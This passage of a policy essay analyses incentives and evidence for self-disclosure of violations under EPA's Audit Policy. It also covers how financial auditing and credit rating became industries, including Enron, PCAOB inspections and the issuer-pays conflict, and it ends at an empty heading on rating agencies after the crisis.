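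The last proposal, "inverse negligence", is an extra fine for violations that the firm would have fixed if it had known about them. This penalises ignorance, whereas criminal law usually punishes a firm more harshly if it knew about the violation. The regulator would need to know roughly what each kind of violation costs to fix, which seems feasible for standard equipment but much less feasible for anything new.

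All these schemes reward a firm for looking for violations by creating a gap between two penalties. A regulator can create that gap by raising one penalty or lowering the other, but lower penalties also make violations cheaper. Pfaff and Sanchirico mention Dana, a legal scholar who argued in 1996 that immunity for audited violations would weaken firms' incentive to prevent them. They answer that higher fines for firms that don't investigate would avoid the problem. They also suggest that EPA try different versions of its policy in different regions or industries and compare the results. We would have learned more from that comparison than from any of the models.

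### Costs that the simple condition leaves out

A firm that discloses a violation must pay to correct it and bear the cost of any lost customers and lawsuits, while a silent firm bears these costs only if it is caught. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) warns that the firm's own audit records may be used against it in such lawsuits. If these costs total x after either disclosure or detection, the firm reports only when p is at least (r + x)/(F + x). The table applies this formula to the factory, with invented figures for correction and lawsuits.

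| The factory's position | Cost after disclosure | Cost if caught | Disclosure pays if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meets all nine conditions | $30,000 | $230,000 | 13% |
| The same, plus $20,000 for correction | $50,000 | $250,000 | 20% |
| The same, plus $40,000 from lawsuits | $90,000 | $290,000 | 31% |
| Lacks systematic discovery, no other costs | $80,000 | $230,000 | 35% |

At a 20% chance of detection, a correction cost of $20,000 is enough to reduce the audit's $4,800 value to zero. But for a missing form, r and x are both close to zero, so disclosure can pay even when detection is very unlikely.

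Heyes describes a 1999 model by Livernois and McKenna in which the cost of correcting a violation changes the regulator's best policy. A firm's pollution control machine may come unplugged, and reporting this obliges the firm to plug it back in. If the penalty for the original failure is too harsh, firms won't report it and more machines will stay off. The regulator needs to make the penalty for hiding a failure sufficiently higher than the penalty for the failure itself.

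Firms with few assets are harder to persuade to report. A company with $100,000 in assets can't pay a fine of $230,000, so its effective fine, F, is $100,000, and disclosing and paying $30,000 looks attractive only if the chance of detection is at least 30%. A company with $30,000 has no reason to disclose unless detection is certain. Heyes cites evidence from Ringleb and Wiggins (1992) that large American corporations deliberately put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets. Kaplow and Shavell point out that the threat of prison can strengthen the incentive to report where fines can't, and that in their model nobody would go to prison, because everyone guilty would report. *Audit Evasion* models a gentler approach, in which the inspecting party shares the cost of the repair.

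Generous relief can also weaken a firm's incentive to comply. At a 20% chance of detection, the option to disclose cuts the factory's expected penalty from $46,000 to $30,000. The factory saved the same $30,000 by not buying the equipment, so it would break even by violating the rule and then confessing. If EPA waived the $30,000 too, the factory would profit. The 21-day deadline should stop most deliberate violators from using the policy this way, since they know about the violation from the start, but a firm may still take less care to avoid accidental violations.

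Stafford, in *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, models both accidental and deliberate violations. When the regulator promises to treat self-policing firms more leniently in future, they audit more and disclose more of their accidental violations. Under some conditions, however, self-policing replaces deliberate compliance, and the environment may be worse off. Guerrero and Innes found similarly mixed results in data on American states from 1989 to 2003. Limited immunity tended to be associated with less toxic pollution, and sweeping immunity with more.

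### When the regulator rarely detects anything

If p is 1%, silence costs the factory $2,300 on average. Even if the penalty were waived entirely, the factory would report only if correction, lawsuits and everything else cost no more than about that sum, and an audit would be worth at most $690. The full penalty would have to be $3 million to make a $30,000 payment attractive. Many firms couldn't pay that, and those that could would have good reason to hire lawyers to contest it. Heyes reviews models in which higher fines lead firms to spend more on contesting cases, sometimes so much more that they also pollute more.

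Self-reporting therefore can't replace detection. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), an evaluation of the EPA's policy, concludes that self-policing reduces inspection costs but doesn't eliminate them, because the regulator must keep up a credible threat. Pfaff and Sanchirico compare this threat to a peacetime army, which costs money even if it never fights. They add that some firms will reasonably decide not to audit and so will have nothing to disclose, which means the regulator will still have to inspect them.

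Low detection can also perpetuate itself. Suppose 300 of 1,000 plants are in violation and the regulator can carry out 100 inspections. Each plant faces a 10% chance of inspection, which is below the 13% threshold, so nobody reports. If all 300 violators reported, the regulator could spread its 100 inspections over the other 700 plants. Their chance of inspection would rise to 14%, which is above the threshold, so each violator would do better to report. Either outcome can therefore last under the same budget and penalties.

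Actual enforcement records pose a problem for all of these models. Heyes reports Harrington's figures for Connecticut, where in an average year officials knew of 800 violations and imposed penalties averaging $221 in 21 cases. The expected fine for a *known* violation was about $6. If firms acted only on expected fines, almost none would have complied, yet most appeared to comply most of the time. Part of the explanation may be that the figures overstated compliance. Regulators usually count a plant as compliant unless they have shown otherwise, and Heyes cites a 1979 GAO estimate that only 3% of the plants listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. Some firms may also report honestly however unlikely a penalty is.

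Harrington's own explanation, from 1988, is more useful to a regulator with few inspectors. In it, the regulator sorts firms by the result of their last inspection. It forgives a violation by a firm with a clean record but moves the firm into a second group, where another violation brings the maximum penalty. A firm in the second group complies partly to avoid the fine and partly to get back into the first group. The regulator can increase the pressure by inspecting the second group more often. This gets more compliance from the same budget, but only if inspectors find some violations to begin with.

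A regulator in this position would do better to raise p before it offers larger discounts. Inspections and protection for employees who report violations can both raise p, since it covers every way a violation might come out. An AI developer deciding whether to report an incident that only its own staff saw faces much the same choice as the factory at 1%.

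## Have penalty-reduction programmes improved reporting and compliance?

EPA's Audit Policy has brought in thousands of disclosures, but in the 1990s, the period with the most detailed evidence, they mostly concerned missing forms and notices. After disclosing, firms faced fewer inspections, and some evidence suggests that they also complied better. It is much harder to say how much of any improvement the policy caused, because EPA offered the penalty reductions to firms across the country at once, leaving researchers no similar group of ineligible firms for comparison.

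*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) reports that EPA formally evaluated the policy only once in its first decade, through the 1999 survey of companies that had already disclosed violations. Most of the evidence comes from academics who compared EPA's disclosure records with its enforcement records.

### The selection problem

Firms choose whether to disclose, so those that do may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to the policy. For example, plants with fewer violations may find it easier to admit one. Suppose inspectors find violations at 10% of the plants that disclose and 30% of the plants that don't. If the two groups already had those rates before the policy began, the policy didn't cause the difference.

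The bias can also make the policy look less effective than it is. A plant that inspectors visit every few months has more reason to disclose than one they ignore, and it may get those visits because its record is bad. Disclosers would then have worse records than other plants even if the policy was helping them.

Researchers can compare each plant with its own past, which controls for differences between plants that stay the same over time but not for changes that coincide with the disclosure. For example, a company that has just hired a capable environmental manager might start auditing, disclose what it finds and replace its worst equipment in the same year. It might have replaced the equipment even without a penalty reduction. A plant that discloses after an unusually bad year will also probably do better the next year, whatever EPA does.

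### Which firms come forward

In theory, firms disclose when they think the regulator would otherwise catch them. Short and Toffel tested this in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), using a large set of disclosures under the Audit Policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement measures or had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Stafford similarly found that facilities handling hazardous waste were more likely to disclose if inspectors visited them often than if they had little chance of a visit.

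Another comparison, by contrast, produced no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure. It covered all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000, and 551 randomly chosen companies that had not used the policy but whose violations were discovered in the same period. If that is right, regulators can do relatively little to encourage firms to disclose violations.

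The conflict may come from the choice of comparison group. Every company in the second group had a known violation, in many cases presumably because an inspector had visited. Comparing disclosers with companies that had already attracted regulators' attention could hide the effect of that attention on disclosure. Stafford's data on regulated facilities seem better suited to the question because they allow a comparison between facilities with many inspections and those with few. But they don't prove that inspections cause disclosure, since a large, complicated plant is likely to have both more inspections and more violations to find.

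The 551 disclosers were also more likely to be large companies. This isn't surprising, because a large company can spread the cost of an audit team over many sites, and a form missing at one site is often missing at all of them. We can therefore learn less about small firms from the disclosures.

### What they disclose

In March 1998 an EPA newsletter highlighted 600 violations that firms had disclosed at 314 facilities. The telephone company GTE accounted for 511 of them. It had failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. The other 89 violations were missing plans for preventing diesel spills. Ten more telecommunications companies then settled 1,300 violations, again mostly failures to report, at over 400 facilities.

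In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico examined whether the GTE case was typical. They obtained EPA's paper files on 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999 and sorted the roughly 3,400 violations in them into the categories EPA uses in ordinary enforcement. They compared these cases with more than 18,000 that EPA had pursued in the same years without a disclosure. Most of the comparison cases were administrative, meaning the agency decides them itself, and about 1,050 were court cases.

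| | Self-disclosed | Administrative cases | Court cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share under EPCRA, the law on reporting hazardous chemicals | 72% | 11% | 2% |
| Share under the Clean Water Act | 7% | 26% | 14% |
| Share under the Clean Air Act | 0.2% | 11% | 21% |
| Share that were reporting or record-keeping failures, under any law | 92% | 18% | 4% |
| Average penalty per violation, before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

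Because a missing report can be more dangerous than a small leak, the penalties are useful as a rough measure of how serious EPA thought each violation was. They were lower for disclosed violations, even under the same law. Under the hazardous-waste law, for example, the average was $468 for a disclosed violation and $20,537 in an administrative case. The Clean Air Act was the exception, but its average for disclosed violations was based on only four violations.

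The data have several weaknesses, but they seem unlikely to overturn the result. Pfaff and Sanchirico classified the disclosed violations by their own judgement. Three very large cases accounted for 1,493 of the 3,400 violations, but reporting failures still made up more than 70% of the disclosures when the two economists counted only the first violation in each case. About half the penalties in the ordinary cases were missing from EPA's records. If every missing penalty had been zero, the administrative average would have fallen to roughly $8,900, still well above $5,674.

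I think the choice of benchmark is a more serious problem. The ordinary cases show what EPA looked for and found, which may not match what firms were doing wrong. The most common disclosed violation, failing to notify authorities about hazardous chemicals on site, made up 58% of disclosures but almost none of the ordinary cases. Either EPA considered these notices too trivial to pursue, or its inspectors rarely noticed when one was missing. If inspectors rarely noticed, the policy gave EPA information it would not otherwise have had, even if each item was minor.

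The tilt towards paperwork has lasted, as the more recent figures from EPA's online portal show.

### Why so few emissions violations?

Part of the explanation may be that EPA can still collect the economic benefit, which makes the policy worth most to a firm that saved very little by breaking the rule. If x is the gravity-based share of the full penalty and p is the chance of detection, a firm that meets every condition gains from disclosing when

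x > 1 − p

Whether disclosure pays depends on the share of the penalty that is waived and the chance of being caught, not on the size of the penalty. GTE had saved $52,264, and EPA excused it from a gravity-based penalty of $2.38 million, about 98% of the two amounts combined. Disclosure would therefore have paid if GTE had thought its chance of being caught was above roughly 2%. Emissions violations usually save a firm more, because the firm avoids buying or running pollution controls. If the savings made up a third of the total penalty, the chance of detection would have to be above 33% for disclosure to pay.

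Pfaff and Sanchirico had separate figures for the economic benefit in only seven other cases. The benefit was 2% or less of the penalty in five of them, and about one-third and two-thirds in the other two. This fits the explanation, but seven cases are too few to test it. EPA has rarely collected the economic benefit, so the explanation also depends on firms having expected the agency to collect it.

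Cost may also matter, since checking whether a form is in the file is presumably cheaper than testing thousands of valves for leaks, though Pfaff and Sanchirico had no data on this. The risk of lawsuits also gives firms more reason to disclose reporting failures than illegal emissions. Roughly speaking, private plaintiffs can't usually sue over a reporting failure that the firm has disclosed and corrected, but people harmed by illegal emissions may still have a claim after the emissions stop.

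Firms may also be disclosing trivial violations to distract EPA from serious ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico asked EPA staff whether disclosure affected later inspections, but the answers were inconclusive.

We also can't tell how many serious violations firms found and fixed without telling EPA. Those fixes would have helped the environment, but they wouldn't appear in EPA's disclosure records. The records do show that disclosure contributed little to EPA's knowledge of serious violations. The disclosed cases contained roughly 290 violations that were not about reporting or record-keeping, compared with about 13,800 in the ordinary cases whose type EPA recorded. Minor disclosures could still have helped by freeing inspectors for more important work, or they could have taken up inspectors' time, and nobody has measured which effect was larger.

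### Disclosers get fewer inspections

In its 1986 auditing policy, EPA refused to promise fewer inspections to firms with audit programmes, calling such a promise "fraught with legal and policy obstacles". It did say that it would probably consider such firms' better performance when deciding where to inspect. EPA later suggested on its website that self-policing could make formal investigations unnecessary.

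Stafford used records of disclosures and enforcement at hazardous-waste facilities to test whether disclosure led to fewer inspections. Facilities that disclosed were inspected less, and the benefit was larger for those with poor records. This makes sense if regulators keep an informal list of suspect facilities, as in Harrington's model. Disclosure may help a suspect facility get off the list, a benefit that doesn't apply to facilities with good records because they were never on it.

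Facilities with poor records therefore have a reason besides the discount to disclose. Stafford concluded that they may be able to disclose strategically to reduce future attention. This gives some support to the idea that minor disclosures serve as a distraction, but it doesn't show what the firms intended, since a facility that had honestly reformed would also disclose and get fewer visits.

EPA seems to have rewarded other voluntary efforts similarly. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, studied the 33/50 programme, in which companies volunteered to cut their toxic pollution. They found evidence that regulators relaxed their scrutiny of participants, and that firms joined partly because they expected this. So joining a voluntary programme isn't reliable evidence that a firm cares about the environment.

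### Did the disclosers improve?

If regulators inspect firms less because they disclose violations, it matters whether those firms can be trusted. The most favourable evidence is in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), which found that regulators used disclosure as a rule of thumb for identifying firms that policed themselves well, and moved enforcement resources away from them. Firms that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing then improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Toffel and Short concluded that the lighter treatment seemed justified.

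An earlier draft of the article found gains only at facilities with clean past records, according to *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), a Government Executive news report. The summary of the final article gives the improvement without that restriction. If the restriction holds, Stafford's result would mean that the facilities with poor records received the largest cut in inspections without improving, while those that did improve received the smallest. The two analyses used different data, so this is unconfirmed. Still, a regulator could guard against it at little expense by continuing to inspect disclosers with bad records as often as before.

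Fewer inspections also make compliance harder to measure. Suppose 1,000 plants disclose, and 300 of them are violating some other rule both before and after. If inspectors visit a random 20% of the plants before the disclosures, they find about 60 violations. If they visit 10% afterwards, they find about 30. Recorded violations halve even though compliance hasn't changed. Researchers can avoid this error by using the share of inspections that find a violation, which stays at about 30%. But real inspectors don't choose plants at random, and if they concentrate on the most suspicious ones, that share also depends on how well they choose.

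Toxic emissions are an alternative measure that doesn't depend on inspections, but the usual US source, the Toxics Release Inventory, consists of facilities' own reports. A company that starts auditing its paperwork may discover emissions it had failed to report, and so appear to pollute more because its reporting has improved.

Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) tested whether audits improve compliance, regardless of whether the firm discloses anything. They studied Michigan manufacturers that produced hazardous waste and accounted for possible differences between facilities that chose to audit and those that didn't. They found that audits had no significant long-run effect on compliance. This doesn't directly contradict Toffel and Short, because a firm can audit without disclosing, but it weakens the assumption behind the Audit Policy that more auditing will lead to better compliance. However,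 the study covers only one state and one set of rules, and an audit might improve compliance for a year without any lasting effect.

### Evidence from state laws

Comparing states avoids part of the selection problem. States that passed audit-privilege or immunity laws did so at different times and on different terms, so Guerrero and Innes could compare industries across states. Their figures covered each industry as a whole, including firms that never audited or disclosed anything. A law that helped only the firms that were already clean would have had little effect on those figures.

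As the previous section mentioned, pollution tended to fall with limited immunity and rise with sweeping immunity. Privilege laws also went with lower pollution. Government enforcement activity fell with privilege and limited immunity, while inspections rose with sweeping immunity. Guerrero and Innes attribute the reductions to more self-auditing, and the harm from sweeping immunity to firms having less reason to prevent pollution.

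These results support EPA's objection to broad immunity but not its objection to privilege. They don't settle the argument about secrecy, since privilege can reduce pollution overall and still deprive an injured neighbour of the evidence needed to win a lawsuit. The results are also subject to selection bias, because legislatures chose whether to pass these laws. A state where industry had enough influence to win broad immunity may have differed from other states in ways that also affected pollution.

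### A programme without penalties

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began as an example of self-regulation without enforcement. The industry's trade association introduced it in the late 1980s, after the disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Members committed to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. In the early years, they faced no explicit sanctions for ignoring the codes, and no outsider had to check whether they followed them.

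King and Lenox (2000) used the Toxics Release Inventory to compare members of the programme with other chemical firms. Firms that polluted more than was usual for their sector were more likely to join. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates they improved more slowly. One explanation is that poor performers joined for the programme's reputation and then did little to improve. Because firms report their own figures, more careful reporting by members could account for some of the gap.

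Unlike the cleaner plants in the earlier example, members of Responsible Care polluted more than other firms before they joined. Someone who compared only pollution levels might have concluded that the programme made firms dirtier. King and Lenox compared how fast firms improved, which is a fairer test, though heavily polluting firms may have found it easier or harder to improve than others.

From 2005 the association required members to have an independent auditor certify their management systems. This should have helped if the main problem had been a lack of outside checks. Vidovic, Delmas and Khanna (2019) compared members with similar non-members and found that membership had no statistically significant effect on toxic emissions, either before or after the requirement. But the certificate covered a firm's procedures rather than the amount it emitted, so the result is only weak evidence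 of what would happen if auditors measured emissions.

Unlike Responsible Care, the Audit Policy is backed by a regulator that can impose a full penalty. This may be why the evidence on it is more favourable, although the two programmes differ in many other ways, including what firms had to do to take part.

### The violations nobody found

All this research relies on violations that came to light or on pollution that firms reported. None of it measures how many violations went both undisclosed and undetected, which is what we most want to know. A rise in disclosures could mean that firms are hiding less or violating more, and a fall could mean that they are complying better or have stopped looking. Researchers also can't work out how many serious violations a typical audit finds, because nobody knows how many audits firms carry out without telling EPA.

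The evidence is also uncertain because the studies of disclosure described here appeared before EPA moved most disclosures to its automated portal in 2015. The portal's immediate notice of "no penalty" for a missing form may attract different firms than negotiation by letter did, and it involves less scrutiny of each case.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* proposes some experiments. In a few jurisdictions, EPA could credibly promise that disclosure would not affect future inspections. If firms then largely stopped disclosing minor violations, they had probably been doing so to avoid inspections. EPA could also try reducing fines for firms whose own audits had helped the agency detect a violation, without requiring those firms to disclose anything. This would test whether the duty to disclose discourages firms from looking for serious problems.

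Random inspections would give EPA a better idea of how many violations go unreported. EPA could sample firms that had disclosed violations and similar firms that had not, then send equally thorough inspectors to both groups without telling them which firms had disclosed. Inspectors would still miss some violations, so a second team would need to recheck some of the sites, much as researchers rechecked auditors' pollution readings in Gujarat, India. EPA could then estimate how many violations each group had failed to report. To learn whether the policy itself had caused the difference, EPA would also have to vary the penalty reduction at random, and offering some firms a smaller reduction would be much harder to defend than a few hundred extra inspections.

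## How did financial auditing, credit rating and certification become industries?

Most of the programmes described so far leave the checking to the firm or to public officials. Private companies have sold checks in finance and manufacturing for more than a century. Their first customers were people with money at stake, such as shareholders, bond buyers and fire insurers. Governments later made many of the checks compulsory, which gave the checkers a steady income even when buyers learned very little from their work.

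### Investors wanted audits before the law required them

The economist George Benston found that outside accountants audited 82% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926, before any federal law required audits. Investors who lived far from a company and couldn't see its books had good reason to prefer companies that had been independently audited.

After the crash of 1929, Congress turned the custom of independent audits into a legal duty. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling securities to the public to publish accounts certified by an independent accountant. It also let investors sue the accountant if those accounts were false, unless the accountant could show it had investigated them reasonably. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which could demand audited accounts from listed companies every year.

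Congress had considered giving the work to government auditors. At a Senate hearing in 1933, Arthur Carter, who led the New York accountants' society, argued for private firms. Senator Alben Barkley asked him who audited the accountants, and Carter replied, "Our conscience." Private firms got the work, and for almost 70 years no public body regularly inspected their audits.

The new laws also did not specify much of what an auditor had to do. In 1938 investigators discovered that managers at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets. Price Waterhouse had audited the company for years without inspecting the stock in its warehouses, because professional custom didn't require it. The next year the profession told auditors to watch companies count their stock and to ask customers directly what they owed.

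### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The largest accounting firms earned about 13% of their revenue from consulting and similar work in 1981 and about half in 1999. An auditor that upset a client could now lose this income as well as its audit fees.

In 2000 Enron, an energy trading company, paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew that Enron's accounting was aggressive, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. That November Enron admitted overstating its profits by nearly $600 million since 1997, largely by leaving debts and losses in partnerships outside its accounts. It filed for bankruptcy in December.

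Andersen's staff had meanwhile shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing listed American companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then the firm had collapsed.

Andersen's audit fee of $25 million a year gave it a reason to keep Enron happy even without the consulting fees. Research from the time is divided on whether selling non-audit services compromised auditors. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more of these services from their auditors. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no sign that auditors who sold more of these services were less willing to warn that a client might fail.

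### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which stopped auditors from selling their audit clients most consulting services, such as bookkeeping or designing financial computer systems. Auditors can still give tax advice with approval. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to another after five years, but the company can keep the same audit firm indefinitely. The Act also moved the job of hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor from managers to an audit committee of independent directors.

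The company still pays its auditor, but the people who prepare its accounts no longer negotiate the fee. Audit committees also have better information than they did in 2001. In 2025 officials interviewed more than 250 committee chairs, who said they used public inspection reports to compare their auditor with its rivals, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*.

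Those reports come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act set up to inspect auditors. Before 2002 the profession had relied mainly on peer review, in which one accounting firm examined another. Deloitte's review of Andersen, published a month after Enron's bankruptcy, was favourable.

The PCAOB gets most of its income from a compulsory fee, so it doesn't depend on winning business from the firms it inspects. The fee comes to $306.0 million for the year, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers pay the rest (SEC 2026). The SEC approves the board's budget each year, so the board can resist pressure from auditors more easily than pressure from the SEC.

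### Are inspected audits better?

Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States, comparing those whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways, but all the companies had to follow American listing rules.

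Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) compared companies whose auditors began to be inspected at different times. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once inspections of its auditor had begun, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. Part of the gain may have come from weak auditors leaving the market. More than 600 small audit firms left between 2001 and 2008, and DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that they had tended to do poorer work than those that stayed.

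The PCAOB's best-known measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. In 2025 inspectors inspected 143 firms and examined parts of 780 audits (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). Companies audited by the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. The table combines Jha's figures with 2023 figures from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025).

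| Audit firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| The Big Four in the US | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| The six US global network firms, including the Big Four | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | | 52% | 18% |
| Smaller US firms outside the networks | | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | | 76% | 58% |

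These rates don't measure the share of all audits that are bad. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, a guide from the audit industry's own body, rightly points out that inspectors choose particular audits and risky areas, and that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. Rates from different years are also comparable only if inspectors choose audits in the same way and judge them just as strictly.

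That is why the 2025 figures caused an argument. The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020 before it rose to 26%, so low figures have a precedent. But EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's latest fall at 1 in 14,000, and argues that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. Partly because the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, the post suggests that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings at the firms' request, though it calls this speculation. The calculation makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the cause was better audits, softer inspections or an easier selection of audits.

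The other rows of the table fit neither explanation well. If inspectors had gone easy on everyone, the foreign members of the networks should have improved too, but they did slightly worse. If only the Big Four had used their influence, that doesn't easily explain why the rate at the other US firms inspected every year fell from 52% to 18%. Canada's regulator, CPAB (2026), found significant problems in 23% of the files it inspected in 2025 and 24% in 2024, so there was no similar improvement in Canada. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, says that his staff are still working out what produced the results. Draft findings are confidential by law, so outsiders can't check whether anyone removed them.

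### The audit regulator in 2026

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members and cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million. The board has since approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

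Enforcement has also fallen. The two regulators began 39 actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58 in 2024, by the consultancy Brattle Group's count (*Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025*, 2026). In September 2026 the board voted to relax QC 1000, its standard for audit firms' internal quality control (Cohn, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*, 2026). The amended standard is due to take effect on 15 December (Bramwell, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, 2026). The board also planned to close the office that represented investors (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

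The way inspectors work may change more than any of this. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), Logothetis wants them to use each audit firm's internal assessments to find risky clients. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that he also plans for them to focus less on individual audit files and more on each firm's system of quality control. This could direct inspectors to the worst audits sooner, but it also reintroduces self-reporting, this time by the auditors. Inspectors would still have to choose and open enough files themselves to notice when a firm's self-assessment was wrong.

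### Who pays for a credit rating?

Credit rating also began with investors as the customers. In 1909 John Moody published a book that gave letter grades to most listed railway bonds. No regulation referred to his grades, and most of the information behind them was already public. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that yields still rose on bonds he graded lower than their market prices implied. Investors seem to have valued having someone else sort the information.

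Regulation then gave investors a second reason to care about ratings. In 1936 US bank regulators barred banks from holding speculative bonds, those rated below investment grade (Carrier Management, 2013). From 1975 the SEC used the ratings of recognised agencies to decide how much capital brokers needed. A bank that must sell a bond when its rating falls will do so even if the downgrade contains no new information. Bernstein and colleagues therefore argue that researchers cannot use modern data to separate the effect of the information in ratings from the effect of the rules.

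In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds it rated. The usual explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy to share a rating manual without paying for it. Issuers were also more willing to pay after the Penn Central railway defaulted that year and investors became nervous. Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

For four years, until 1974, bond issuers paid Moody's for ratings while investors paid S&P. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P also began charging issuers. Using Moody's ratings as a benchmark helped separate the effect of the change in fees from that of changes in the economy. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid for them. Once issuers paid, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

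The increase occurred only among bonds that meant higher fees for S&P or had weaker credit. This makes innocent explanations, such as S&P becoming more optimistic about bonds in general, less likely. However, the comparison doesn't show which agency's ratings were more accurate before 1974, and S&P may have been too harsh while investors paid for its ratings.

Rating agencies can gain business by giving higher ratings. In 2010 Moody's and Fitch, the third large agency, moved American municipal bonds onto the scale they used for companies, which raised many of the ratings. Beatty and colleagues (2019) found in *Do Rating Agencies Benefit from Providing Higher Ratings?* that the two agencies' fees and market shares then grew. The new scale may well have been fairer to cities, which rarely default, but the agencies still benefited from the higher ratings.

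Charging investors for ratings doesn't remove the conflict of interest. An insurer that must hold more capital against low-rated bonds would like a high rating on a bond that pays a high yield. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade such bonds. Fazeli blames rules that depend on ratings, regardless of who pays for the ratings.

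### Does competition make ratings better?

Regulators had long complained that Moody's and S&P dominated the credit rating market. Fitch's growth from the late 1990s, partly through mergers, made it possible to test whether a third large agency would help. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared industries in which Fitch grew at different rates. They found that where Fitch's share rose, Moody's and S&P's ratings moved closer to AAA, the top grade. Those ratings also became less closely related to bond yields and worse at predicting defaults.

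If issuers choose the agency, a new competitor gives them another agency from which to seek a high rating. But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing for other reasons. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question, controlling more strictly for differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels. It is therefore uncertain whether competition inflated ratings, and neither this result nor the earlier one suggests that it made them stricter.

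### Why the mortgage ratings failed

Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold slices of the bundle to investors. Losses fell on the lowest slices first, so the top slice could get a AAA credit rating even though many of the borrowers were risky.

Suppose a bundle holds 1,000 loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and investors lose half the value of each loan that defaults. The lower slices absorb the first 20% of losses, so the top slice loses money only if more than 400 borrowers default. If defaults are independent, about 100 borrowers will default, and more than 400 defaults is practically impossible. Now suppose there is a one in ten chance that house prices fall everywhere. Each borrower's risk of default is 50% if prices fall and about 5.6% if they don't. The average is still 10%, so examining any single loan would not reveal the difference. But when prices fall,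 about 500 borrowers default, the bundle loses 25% of its value and the top slice loses money. The chance of this has risen from almost nothing to one in ten.

The agencies' models gave too little weight to the possibility of a national fall in house prices. The agencies also generally accepted lenders' loan data without checking borrowers' stated incomes. A few banks brought them most of their mortgage deals. In a sample that the SEC examined in 2008, 12 banks had arranged about 80% of the deals. One of these banks could take dozens of deals to another agency, whereas a company that wants a rating on its bonds is one client among thousands.

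Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model and notes that even in this market, securities with better ratings defaulted less often. But that is little comfort to investors who bought AAA securities because they were supposed to be nearly riskless.

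### Rating agencies after the crisis

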